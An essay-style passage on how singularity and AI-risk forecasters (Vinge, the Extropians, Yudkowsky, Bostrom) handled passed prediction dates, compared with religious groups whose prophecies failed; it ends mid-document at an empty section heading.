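# How singularity and AI risk communities responded when predicted dates passed

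## The communities and what it means for a predicted date to pass

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive technical progress and the future becomes hard to foresee. Since the early 1990s, a small group of programmers, philosophers and science-fiction writers has expected it within a lifetime. Some hoped it would end death and poverty, while others feared it would cause human extinction. Many of them have predicted dates for it or for steps towards it, and many of those dates have now passed. Judging how they responded requires knowing who they were and exactly what they had claimed.

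### From Good's machine to the AI risk community

Most of the forecasts rest on an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that once engineers have a machine that is good enough at design, they can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He made the argument more precise in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine can design better machines than people can, and those machines can design better ones still. Good called this process, which leaves human intelligence far behind, an intelligence explosion.

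People now usually call such a machine a superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defines it as an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. A large company does not qualify, since it is not an intellect and does many things worse than one person can. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, or even a computer.

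Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "singularity" the name of the event. His paper *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier, but Vinge read him as meaning ordinary progress that keeps accelerating, whereas Vinge considered the arrival of superhuman minds essential to the idea.

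People who give a year for "the singularity" may mean different events. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted singularity talk into three schools, and the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that grew up around his writing, associates each with a person. It links the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil with accelerating change, in which technology speeds up its own progress along smooth curves; Vinge with the event horizon, beyond which nobody can predict the future; and Good with the intelligence explosion.

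The Extropians were the first organised group to argue about all this at length. They were part of the transhumanist movement, which wants to use technology to take people beyond present human limits, and were active from the late 1980s to the mid-2000s. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Max More and Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, but the institute's email list perhaps mattered more than either. A reporter for The Observer (1995) met some of the Extropians in an apartment in Culver City, including programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. In *The Extropian Creed* (2000), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described them less favourably, as "computer geeks and general high-tech freaks" who wanted every technology as fast as possible.

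They had no official date. Krieger, Forste and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, give disagreement with at least one other extropian as a mark of being one, and offer 2035 only as "the most common guess" for the near edge of the singularity. (The surviving copy carries a later editor's changes, up to 2011, so not every word goes back to the 1990s.)

Singularitarians did more than predict the singularity. According to the Alignment Forum, Mark Plus coined the term "Singularitarian", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on AI, asked him for "ownership of the word". Under the older definition, a Singularitarian was someone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) added that a Singularitarian must also consider greater-than-human intelligence desirable and work to create it.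 He insisted that the singularity was natural and non-mystical, and suggested that anyone who wanted Armageddon should call themselves an Armageddonist instead. The movement formed around his Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

That institute is one root of today's AI risk community, the researchers, writers and donors who try to stop advanced AI from killing or disempowering humanity. Max More, commenting in the Roots of Progress newsletter, says Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropian milieu. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces another strand back to Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage.

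### Why hope and fear shared members and dates

Often the same people made both the optimistic and the pessimistic forecasts. Good wrote in 1959 that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. His later paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, but it also says that a happy outcome depends on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to control it. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage often drop that condition. Vinge kept it when he quoted Good in 1993, but Bostrom's history leaves it out. Vinge thought both immortality and extinction were possible.

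Yudkowsky's *Principles* has the same mixture. Under the heading "Apotheosis", he holds out the prospect of endless growth for every human being, but a few lines later he allows that superintelligences with no reason to be fond of people might break them up for "spare atoms". He also says that he had once been sure a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, but that things now looked more complicated. A person can change his mind in this way about what the event will do without having to change when he expects it.

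The social overlap was plain in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge replied, and the debate then ran for two weeks on the Extropians' list. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) names everyone he invited, including Good, More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and all five of the people Bostrom singles out for thanks in his own paper on superintelligence. The invitations show whom Hanson thought worth asking, but they do not prove that everyone invited took part.

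The dates overlapped because forecasters used similar arithmetic, which did not depend on whether the new minds would be kind. They estimated the computing power of a human brain and of current machines, then counted the doublings between them. In 1998, Krieger and colleagues put the gap at a factor of about 50,000, comparing one brain with the computers one could buy for the cost of an engineer. Sixteen doublings cover that gap (2<sup>16</sup> is 65,536), and at two years each they take 32 years, giving a date near 2030. Vinge also argued from the steady improvement of hardware.

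Not everyone accepted the method. The Singularity Institute eventually said that it did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur. It suspected that the obstacle was the need for new insight into software, which Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) would not supply. Bostrom rarely makes concrete predictions, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

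### What counts as failure

Some forecasts name a single year. LessWrong, for example, gives 2045 as Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Such a forecast fails if the year ends without the event, but how easily people can tell depends on the event. A smooth exponential curve has no abrupt change, so two observers in 2046 could look at the same world and disagree about whether a singularity had happened.

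Some definitions of the singularity make it even harder to tell whether a predicted date has failed. One sense in the Extropian FAQ is the moment when technological progress is fastest, which nobody can identify until progress has slowed. The FAQ describes Vinge's sense as the horizon of what we can usefully say about the future, and Krieger and colleagues note that this horizon would move with us. A predicted date for the singularity in Vinge's sense can therefore never fail.

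Vinge predicted a window, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The uneventful passing of 2005 was therefore consistent with his forecast, and nobody can judge the forecast too early until the end of 2030. Even then, a later arrival would not strictly prove him wrong, because he said only that it would surprise him.

A **median** is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Good never used the term, but he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which puts his median no later than 2000.

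A median is the hardest of these forms to prove wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening by some date and it doesn't happen, he gave that outcome a 50% chance too. The miss is still evidence, and its strength can be measured by comparing his forecast with a rival's. If the rival gave the event only a 10% chance by that date, he gave the actual outcome a 90% chance, so the evidence favours him by 1.8 to 1, which is not much. If the forecaster had said 90% instead of 50%, the ratio would be 9 to 1. To judge the forecaster properly, an outsider needs his whole probability distribution, and preferably many of his forecasts.

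A forecaster's median date can also move later without the forecaster admitting a mistake. Suppose the median date arrives, the event has not happened, and the forecaster has learned nothing else. All the remaining probability lies in the later half of the original distribution, so the new median is the date that used to mark 75%. A later date may therefore correct an error, or it may only reflect the time that has passed without the event.

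Bostrom expected leading AI laboratories to have brain-equivalent hardware within ten years of its first appearance in the best supercomputers, or sooner if funding agencies came to see the potential. The "sooner" part is wrong only if the agencies did see it and the hardware still took the full ten years. If the money never came, that part is untested. Judging a forecast that depends on effort therefore requires establishing whether the effort was made. Unless the forecaster specified a sum or a number of staff beforehand, he is the person best placed to say afterwards that the effort fell short, and an outsider can hardly contradict him.

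**A list of milestones** gives each step its own date, so each prediction can fail separately. Bostrom calculated from Moore's law that the fastest supercomputer would reach 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, his low estimate for the brain, between 2004 and 2008, and 10<sup>17</sup>, his high estimate, between 2015 and 2024. He also made what he called a "wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them.

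In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom checked supercomputer speeds and found that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower mark on schedule. The neuroscience step is harder to check because he named no test for whether researchers knew enough. He also reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. A forecaster can be right about the steps that are easy to measure and still learn little about the one people care about most.

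### A missed date, a changed date and a lost belief

Critics and followers both tend to confuse three things that can happen to a forecast. The first is disconfirmation, which happens when the date passes without the event, whether or not anyone responds. Good's forecast was disconfirmed in this way at the end of 2000.

A forecaster may also change a predicted date, or his confidence in it, before it arrives. Bostrom's paper made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. In a March 2008 postscript, he explained that a "case for" does not rule out a case against, and that he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability under 50%. Readers might call this a retreat or a clarification, but it came 25 years before the deadline, so it cannot count as a response to a failed date.

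The forecaster may instead give up the underlying belief, which does not logically depend on the date. Vinge wrote in 1993 that if no singularity were coming, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work that further improvement needed. A forecaster who saw that happen would have had reason to drop the idea long before 2030. But if 2030 passed without a singularity, a forecaster could also decide that the timing was off and go on believing.

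Vague wording can hide how a person's view changed. According to Barrat, Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for some thirty years, recalled that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. Her remark alone does not show whether he stopped expecting it, expected it later, or came to fear it.

### How the cases were chosen

The six cases that follow are Vinge, the Extropian list, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, Kurzweil, a group of forecasts that depended on effort or funding, and *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In each case, somebody wrote the forecast down, its date has at least partly passed, and one can trace what the forecaster or the followers said next. Good meets the first two conditions but is not included because Pendleton's recollection does not connect Good's change of mind with the missed date.

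The rule favours people who write things down and leave them where others can find them. Somebody who read the Extropians' list in 1996, believed in a near singularity, and quietly lost interest ten years later has left no record of the change. The list's archives are also incomplete. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the newer archive begins about a year and a half after the older one stops. The people who qualify disproportionately have a reputation to protect or a habit of checking their own predictions in public, so the share who admitted a mistake is a poor guide to how ordinary believers behaved.

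## What religious groups did when their dates failed

Social scientists have studied failed dates mostly in small religious groups, where the prediction is often exact and believers may give up a great deal for it. The best-known study is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a group near Chicago that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a flood. Psychologists, sociologists and New Testament scholars built on it. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) argues from newly unsealed papers that the book's central claims are false.

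### The flying-saucer group as the book described it

Dorothy Martin, whom the book calls Marian Keech, was a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois. She believed that beings from space sent her messages by automatic writing, in which an outside force supposedly moves the writer's hand. In 1954 the messages told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that aliens would collect her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. They were former missionaries who ran a discussion group on UFOs and the occult. According to the book, the psychologists heard of the group through a Chicago newspaper story that resulted from one of Charles's press releases. They and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers.

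The psychologists began their study expecting a failed prophecy to leave committed believers more convinced than before and to make them recruit harder. They based this on what Festinger called cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with known facts or with one's own conduct. Someone who has lost a job over a prophecy feels this sharply when the day passes and nothing happens. He can't change what happened to his job, and dropping the belief would mean admitting that he lost it for nothing. But he can find more people who agree with him, and a belief looks more likely to be true when others come to share it.

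They attached five conditions to this, which *When the Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) lists. Believers must hold the belief with deep conviction, and it must affect how they act. They must have done things for its sake that are hard to undo. The prediction must be specific enough to fail outright, and the evidence of failure must be undeniable. Each believer must also have the support of other believers, because a person who faced the failure alone was expected to give up.

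In the book's account, Martin's group briefly sought publicity in August and September 1954 and then withdrew. By December newspapers were mocking the group, and it refused most interviews. On the night of 20 December the believers waited in Martin's house, having removed all metal from their clothes and learned a password for the saucer. Martin sent them outside to meet it several times. Some drifted away. Early on the 21st she received what became known as the Christmas message: the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members then contacted reporters themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve in case the aliens came late.

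Festinger and his co-authors treated this sudden appetite for publicity as the surge in recruiting they had predicted. They blamed the group's breakup on outside events. Martin fled Chicago because of threats to commit her to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting accusations of insanity and trying to keep custody of their children. The researchers maintained that the faith of all three remained "firm, unshaken and lasting", and implied that the same mechanism could explain why the early Christians preached so eagerly after the crucifixion.

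### What the researchers' own notes contain

Kelly worked from Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, Martin's channelled messages and the UFO magazines of the time, and found that the group had been recruiting for most of the year. In April 1954 Martin's aliens were already telling her to look for followers. In September and October the magazine *Roundhouse* printed Laughead's letters about the flood, although the book claims that nobody published the first one. Martin's work with high-school students brought her into conflict with the local police. According to one observer's notes, she said that her job until the cataclysm was to gather recruits. Festinger and Schachter themselves watched Laughead and others try to win over five teenage boys, and called it "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids".

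Two visits to Martin's house show how much the evidence for increased recruiting depended on the psychologists' interpretation. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery lots. The book places this visit in a period of minimal recruiting. On 18 December, Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for more than an hour and a half. The book gives this as an example of aggressive recruiting, though the predicted flood was still three days away. The psychologists could reply that the aliens had already missed a first appointment. But if any small disappointment counts as a failed prophecy, almost any recruiting can count as a response to failure.

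Kelly shows that the book is wrong to contrast a secretive group before the date with an evangelising one after it. He does not measure how much recruiting went on in each period, so he has not ruled out an increase. The evidence for an increase is mainly the group's calls to the press, for which Kelly has a simpler explanation. Members had little time for reporters who made fun of them while they were preparing to leave the planet, but they wanted to give their side when they were still in Oak Park the next morning. Any increase was also brief. Marsh Ray, a paid observer who arrived on Christmas Day, saw no leadership and no sign of recruiting.

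The observers also helped to produce the behaviour they were studying. Martin's followers believed Riecken was a spiritually important figure, "Brother Henry", and he played along. On the night of the failure he pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed, ridiculed Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help, and Laughead answered with a long speech about how he had given up nearly everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken took the speech as confirmation of the theory. He then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened at once, Festinger noted, and started writing the Christmas message.

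Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood, and she faked automatic writing for a member of the Michigan group. Martin took the arrival of Williams and a fellow observer as independent confirmation of the prophecy. When a university psychologist came to check on the Laughead children, Williams revealed that she was a covert researcher and told the psychologist to drop the investigation. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, an article on the dispute, puts the authors and their paid observers at a third of the group's membership.

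Kelly overstates one detail. He writes in his abstract that Riecken admitted he "precipitated" the climactic events of the study, but Riecken wrote in his note only that he had precipitated "quite a scene" in the house. Still, the sequence of events makes it hard to believe that the group would have produced the Christmas message unaided.

Martin later backed away from the prophecy. In 1955 *The Saucerian*, a UFO magazine, reported her saying that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. She continued channelling messages for the rest of her life under the name Sister Thedra, and her followers compiled twenty-four volumes of her teachings. The volumes contain no defence of the 1954 prophecy or the Christmas message.

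### Which claims still stand

Kelly calls Martin's statements a recantation, which is the most disputable part of his case. Martin said she had never really expected the saucers, but she could say that without admitting that the prophecy was wrong. In the same magazine, Laughead suggested that it was their spirits that had been lifted, which comes close to claiming that the prophecy had come true in another form. Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted.

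Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO and conspiracy beliefs, told The Debrief that the focus on recruiting was too narrow, and that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief after the failure. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) offers some support for this. It opens with a message dated 1985 from "Mrs. Keech" warning of greater winds, fires and floods. Thirty years later, Martin had given up the date but still expected the catastrophe.

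Kelly answers that Festinger and his co-authors never suggested that the followers of a failed Christian prophet should have abandoned Christianity. By the same standard, he argues, a continuing belief in aliens does not count as a belief that survived disconfirmation. This is a fair way to test the book, but it is less helpful for understanding what believers do after a failed date, because some keep the general belief and drop the particular prediction.

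Gulyas accepts that the study had ethical problems, but doubts that they undermine cognitive dissonance theory as much as Kelly thinks. He is probably right, because discrediting the field study removes a famous example of dissonance but does not show that people feel no discomfort when facts contradict their beliefs.

Kelly also charges that the researchers knew their claims were false. His best evidence is a conflict between two published accounts. According to the book, of 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, only eight were heavily committed and eighteen could hardly be called members. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 people who believed completely. At least one of these accounts is misleading, and the notes show that the researchers knew about recruiting that they left out of the book. The notes don't show what the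 researchers concluded from it, and Kelly himself writes that "History is silent" on whether the three still believed in their theory.

Long before this dispute, *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) criticized scholars for reducing the theory to whether believers recruit after a failure. A failed date can also change how firmly people believe and whether their group holds together. In other groups, recruitment, belief and cohesion often did not change together.

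### Adventists, Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses

William Miller's followers expected Jesus to return in 1844. Festinger and his co-authors, who used them as a historical example, wrote that the movement had "virtually disappeared" by the spring of 1845. Melton replies that several million Millerites are alive today. He presumably means the Adventist churches, since Religion News Service's *When Trumpian prophecy fails* (2020) describes the Seventh-day Adventists as the heirs of Miller's followers. Both sides could be partly right, because a small remnant could have carried the tradition through 1845 and recruited nearly everyone who came later.

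Hardyck and Braden (1962) studied a Pentecostal group, the Church of the True Word, that expected a nuclear attack. According to Balch and colleagues, 135 believers went into fallout shelters, and 103 stayed underground for 42 days until their prophet told them to come out. In interviews afterwards, their belief was as firm as ever. They said that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn an apathetic world, and that war was still close. Yet they didn't try to convert anyone, despite having plenty of chances. Kelly summarises the study as finding that the believers neither kept their conviction nor recruited, but this fuller account supports him only on the lack of recruiting.

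According to Religion News Service, the Jehovah's Witnesses trace their origins to Charles Taze Russell's followers. Russell had predicted that 1914 would see God's earthly kingdom completely in place. Other key dates in their history are 1918, 1925 and 1975. The organisation survived all of these dates, but according to Kelly, Zygmunt's review of its missionary work (1970) found that failed predictions reduced recruiting, and Singelenberg (1989), who studied Dutch Witnesses after 1975, also found that failure had harmed recruiting.

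Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, doubts that failed prediction is the right way to describe Jehovah's Witnesses. He accepts that some of their speculations failed, but argues that their dates changed mainly because their understanding of biblical chronology changed, and that they use prophecy more to discern a divine plan in history than to forecast. But a failed date is a good reason to revise a chronology, so it is hard to tell whether the Witnesses changed a date because their understanding had changed or because the date had failed.

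### Twenty failed dates in Montana

The most detailed record is of the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant, a sect based in Missoula, Montana, that probably never had more than 200 members. Its leader, Leland Jensen, was a chiropractor whom the mainstream Baha'is had expelled in 1960. In 1969 a court convicted him of molesting a fifteen-year-old patient, and in prison he had a revelation that he was the "Joshua" promised in the Book of Zechariah. He later announced that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980 and kill a third of humanity within an hour.

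Balch and colleagues began observing the sect about a month before that date. They joined believers in three shelters on the day and interviewed 41 of Jensen's followers over the next six months. They chose the group before its prophecy failed, so its survival could not have influenced their choice.

The sect met all five of Festinger's conditions. About 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. Members ran up large bills building shelters, and some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near Jensen. Jensen had written that a religion that could not name the day and the hour lacked divine guidance. Members were also practised recruiters, with a teacher's manual and a club for improving their public speaking.

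When 5:55 passed, the people in the community shelter barely mentioned it. A large group went out to dinner and ate mostly in silence, and by midnight about two-thirds of those who had been in the shelter before the deadline had left. Jensen moved the date of the war to 7 May and then suggested 22 or 23 May, but by then nobody seemed to believe him. He later admitted that he had been "grasping at straws". On 16 May he told the 36 followers at a feast to teach as they never had before and offered them a box of his books to distribute, but nobody took one. Hardly anyone recruited that summer, and feast attendance fell from about 80 on the eve of the predicted war to 11 by late September.

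Some members kept their faith despite poor attendance. Six months after the failure, the researchers could find only four defectors in Missoula. Everyone else there still professed belief in Jensen, though many admitted occasional doubts. Nearly everyone elsewhere left. The whole Arkansas group gave up on Jensen, and by the end of the summer only three believers remained in Colorado and perhaps two in Wyoming.

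Hardyck and Braden had suggested two reasons why believers sometimes don't recruit after a prophecy fails. Believers who aren't ridiculed have less reason to justify themselves to outsiders, and those in a close community don't need new converts. Both reasons fit Jensen's sect, which the press treated fairly and whose members had strong ties to one another. Neither explains why his followers were so demoralised when the True Word believers were not.

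Balch and colleagues think that how a group responded depended on where its members were when the date passed. The True Word shelters had an intercom, so leaders could deal with doubts as soon as they arose. Martin's followers were together in one house and heard an official explanation within hours. Jensen's were scattered, with no plan for staying in touch, and heard his changing explanations by word of mouth. Kelly's findings weaken this comparison, because Riecken helped bring about the quick explanation in Martin's house and her group dissolved anyway. The contrast between the True Word group and Jensen's still holds, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

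Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, followed the sect through twenty predictions up to 1995. Jensen made two of them, and his deputy Neal Chase made the other eighteen with his approval. (The paper states that nobody defected for six months after the 1980 failure, which does not fit what the earlier study reported about Colorado.)

The prediction for April 1986 was that the earth's gravity would capture Halley's comet, which would pelt the planet with debris and crash into it a year later. Members discussed this eagerly but hardly prepared for it. Before the date, some were already suggesting that God might be testing them again, or that Jensen was "only a man". The morning after, members went to work or school as usual.

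By the 1990s, Chase was repeatedly predicting the nuclear destruction of New York. The members who had lived through the earlier failures were the least likely to take him seriously. "I think we're immune to it now," said a former official of the sect's governing council, who thought most people would be shocked if a prediction came true. In 1996 the researchers found only one member who still placed much emphasis on the dates.

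Jensen and Chase behaved much more as Festinger's theory predicts. After each failed prediction they issued press releases, gave interviews and urged members to recruit. In 1994, after a long series of failures, Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record". Balch and colleagues conclude that the theory goes wrong because it doesn't distinguish leaders from followers.

Even the leaders eventually adapted. They asked for less preparation, predicted smaller disasters and, from 1993, hedged before the date arrived. Meanwhile, members put the energy they had once spent preparing for war into a public-access television show, Sunday services and committees with elected officers. Sociologists call this goal displacement, in which an organisation gradually replaces its original aim with something it can achieve.

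### How groups explain the failure

Melton reports that Zygmunt divided the responses of religious groups into three kinds. A group may admit that it got the timing wrong and set a later or vaguer date (re-dating). It may blame some force, inside or outside the group, for interfering with the timetable (blame-shifting). Or it may assert that the prophecy came true, at least in part (claimed fulfilment).

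Jensen and Chase used all three. Balch and colleagues identified at least seven kinds of explanation. The table matches these approximately to Zygmunt's scheme, which Balch and colleagues did not attempt to do.

| Explanation | Example | Zygmunt's type |
|---|---|---|
| It came true spiritually | Jensen said in 1986 that a "spiritual stone" had hit the earth instead of the comet | Claimed fulfilment |
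| It came true physically, in another way | Jensen said that worldwide press coverage in 1980 was the "bowl of wrath" of Revelation | Claimed fulfilment |
| The date was a miscalculation | Chase had New York's destruction down for November 1992, then added a biblical "season" of three months to reach the World Trade Center bombing of February 1993 | Re-dating, then claimed fulfilment |
| God granted a reprieve | Jensen said in 1980 that God had given the sect more time to recruit 144,000 people | Blame-shifting |
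| It was a prediction, not a prophecy | Chase said that he only interpreted the Bible, and interpreters make mistakes | None |
| The leaders had a duty to warn | Chase said that keeping silent about so many signs would have put blood on their hands | None |
| It was a test | Jensen later called the 1980 date "God's fire drill" | None |

Zygmunt's scheme does not cover excuses that protect the forecaster instead of the forecast. Chase could accept that a date had failed and still present himself as a careful reader of scripture who had done his duty. Such excuses also work when made in advance. Ordinary members began turning the explanations for the failed 1980 date into disclaimers before the 1986 date, years before Jensen and Chase did the same. Someone who has already said that a date may only be a test has little dissonance to reduce when the date fails.

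Melton thinks claimed fulfilment is the most important of the three responses. He argues that a group may first admit it got the timing wrong, but the explanation that lasts is usually spiritualization, in which believers reinterpret the predicted visible event as an invisible one that nobody can check.

His main example is the Universal Link, a network of spiritual groups that grew up after an Englishman, Richard Grave, reported visits from a Christlike figure in 1961. The figure promised to reveal himself by Christmas morning 1967 "through the medium of nuclear evolution", and members expected an event that everyone would see. When nothing happened, Nellie Cain, who belonged to a group in Michigan, wrote that people had taken the words too literally. A year later she claimed that there had been a great outpouring of cosmic energy over the previous twelve months, a claim that no observation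 could have disproved.

The followers of the English prophetess Joanna Southcott did something similar. In 1814, at 64, she announced that she would bear a holy child named Shiloh. She showed signs of pregnancy, but no child came and she died soon afterwards. George Turner told her followers that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most of them stayed. Turner then predicted that the child would return in 1820, and lost credibility when the child did not appear. John Wroe, who gained from Turner's fall, taught that Shiloh would return after an indefinite period of testing.

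Melton pairs spiritualization with reaffirmation, through which a group repairs its social ties. Members meet, sing familiar hymns, urge one another to stand firm and look to their leaders for guidance. He expects this to work because a millennial group is rarely organised around its prediction, and members can return to their wider beliefs and shared life.

Jensen's followers returned to basic Baha'i teachings only after weeks of avoiding each other and quarrelling. They showed little interest in his claim that the 1980 prophecy had come true. The explanation they repeated most was that Noah, too, had predicted the flood several times before it came. Melton's account of the Universal Link relies on the words of its leaders and active members, so it may describe the people who write for a movement better than its ordinary members.

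### How often groups survive

Melton wrote that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups. Dawson (1999) reviewed the published cases in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists* and reached a more cautious version of that view. He agreed that many groups survive, but thought Festinger had made too much of recruiting. He also warned against relying on Martin's group, because so many of its believers were researchers. In his table, he rated the Lubavitch Hasidim, a Jewish movement, as having survived "quite well" and the UFO group Chen Tao as having survived in a weakened state. He could think of no group that had started to recruit after a failure and then died, though Martin's group comes close by Festinger's own account.

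Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that groups most often die out after their prophecies fail. He thinks earlier reviewers missed this because of survivorship bias, since surviving groups are much easier to find than defunct ones. For example, suppose that 100 groups set a date and 80 of them dissolve within a year. A scholar who starts looking ten years later finds all 20 survivors but only eight of the defunct groups. The survival rate among the 28 groups found is 71%, while the true rate is 20%.

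Kelly also rechecked the cases that earlier reviewers had counted as survivals. Of the five that Melton cited, two had disintegrated immediately, one had lost a large share of its members, and nobody can establish what happened to another. Dawson listed a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as having survived "quite well", although it was already defunct according to his own source. Both men counted Martin's group as a survivor. These corrections seriously weaken the claim that groups usually survive. They are weaker evidence that groups usually die, because a group that loses many members has still survived, and five cases are very few.

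A group that dissolved after a failed date might have dissolved anyway. *The Survival of New Religious Movements*, a review of a book about what happens after founders die, quotes Melton's remark that new religions that die mostly do so in their first decade. He blames a lack of public response or a founder who cannot organise followers. Flying-saucer clubs were even more fragile, and Kelly quotes a historian who found that some lasted no more than a few months. Martin's group might therefore have dissolved in 1955 even if she had never predicted a flood. Measuring how much a failed date adds to the risk would require comparing such groups with others of the same age and kind that never set a date.

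Kelly also found that groups that draw their dates from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better after a failure than groups that depend on personal revelation or on a leader who claims to be divine or psychic. One likely reason is that an interpreter can be wrong without discrediting the text. Chase relied on this distinction when he said that he and Jensen could not be false prophets because they did not claim to be prophets. Martin could not use this defence because she said the aliens had given her the date directly.

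An older tradition also gives members beliefs to fall back on when a prediction fails. Balch and colleagues pointed out that Jensen's followers had more than a century of Baha'i teaching to draw on, while Martin's, in their view, had only her prediction in common. Kelly's evidence, however, shows that many of Martin's followers had held New Age beliefs before they met her, and that some stayed in those circles afterwards. They could leave her group without giving up much of what they believed.

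Many groups draw authority from both scripture and personal revelation. Jensen worked out his dates from scripture and the measurements of pyramids, but he based his right to interpret them on a revelation in a prison cell. Southcott's claims began with her own visions, and Turner later defended them with a verse from the Book of Revelation.

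## Vernor Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030

Vernor Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which anyone could check. He gave two deadlines in the same paper, 2023 and 2030, and people have since judged him by one or the other.

### Two deadlines in one paper

In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and expected that "the human era will be ended" shortly after. This put the first deadline in 2023. Taken literally, the wording covers only the means, which people could have without using them. But in the body of the paper, Vinge wrote that he believed superhuman intelligence would actually be created within the thirty years.

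Vinge gave the second deadline in a bracketed aside. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. The date in a forecast of "thirty years from now" moves later each time someone repeats it, so Vinge named calendar years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." By "this event" he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He attached no probability to either deadline. The simplest way to reconcile the two is to assume that he expected the event by 2023 and would have been surprised if it had not happened by 2030.

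The hardware argument depended on how far computers still fell short of a human brain, and experts disagreed widely. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that equal hardware was 10 to 40 years away, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window lies just inside that range, though he did not say he had based it on Moravec's estimate. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, so machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap takes about 20 years to close and a ten-billionfold gap about 66. Vinge thought the singularity might never come if the gap was that large.

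Vinge expected the software to take many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The weakest part of his forecast was the lack of a trend line for software like the one he had for hardware.

### What he said as the window opened

Natasha Vita-More interviewed Vinge in 1997 and asked whether he had changed his mind about the timing. According to her husband, More, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that his estimates were the same and that he did not consider the event certain. (The interview has 2004 as the early limit instead of 2005, which may be a slip.)

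In 2003 Vinge annotated his essay, calling the range of dates still "reasonable" and adding what he now considered the strongest argument against a singularity. In 1993 he had told readers to watch for hardware levelling off. He now worried that people might have all the hardware they needed and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. A millionfold improvement in hardware would then be worth only twice as much as a thousandfold one, and exponential progress in chips would produce only slow, linear progress in what programs can do.

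Vinge gave at least two talks on the subject in 2005, the year his window opened. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he advised against trusting any "single grand projection" and presented the singularity as one of four scenarios. The others were a collapse of semiconductor technology, a permanent dependence on old software, and law enforcement by computers embedded everywhere. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future without a catastrophe. This is weaker than his 1993 claim, because the most likely of several scenarios can still have a chance well below half.

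### How the singularity might fail to happen

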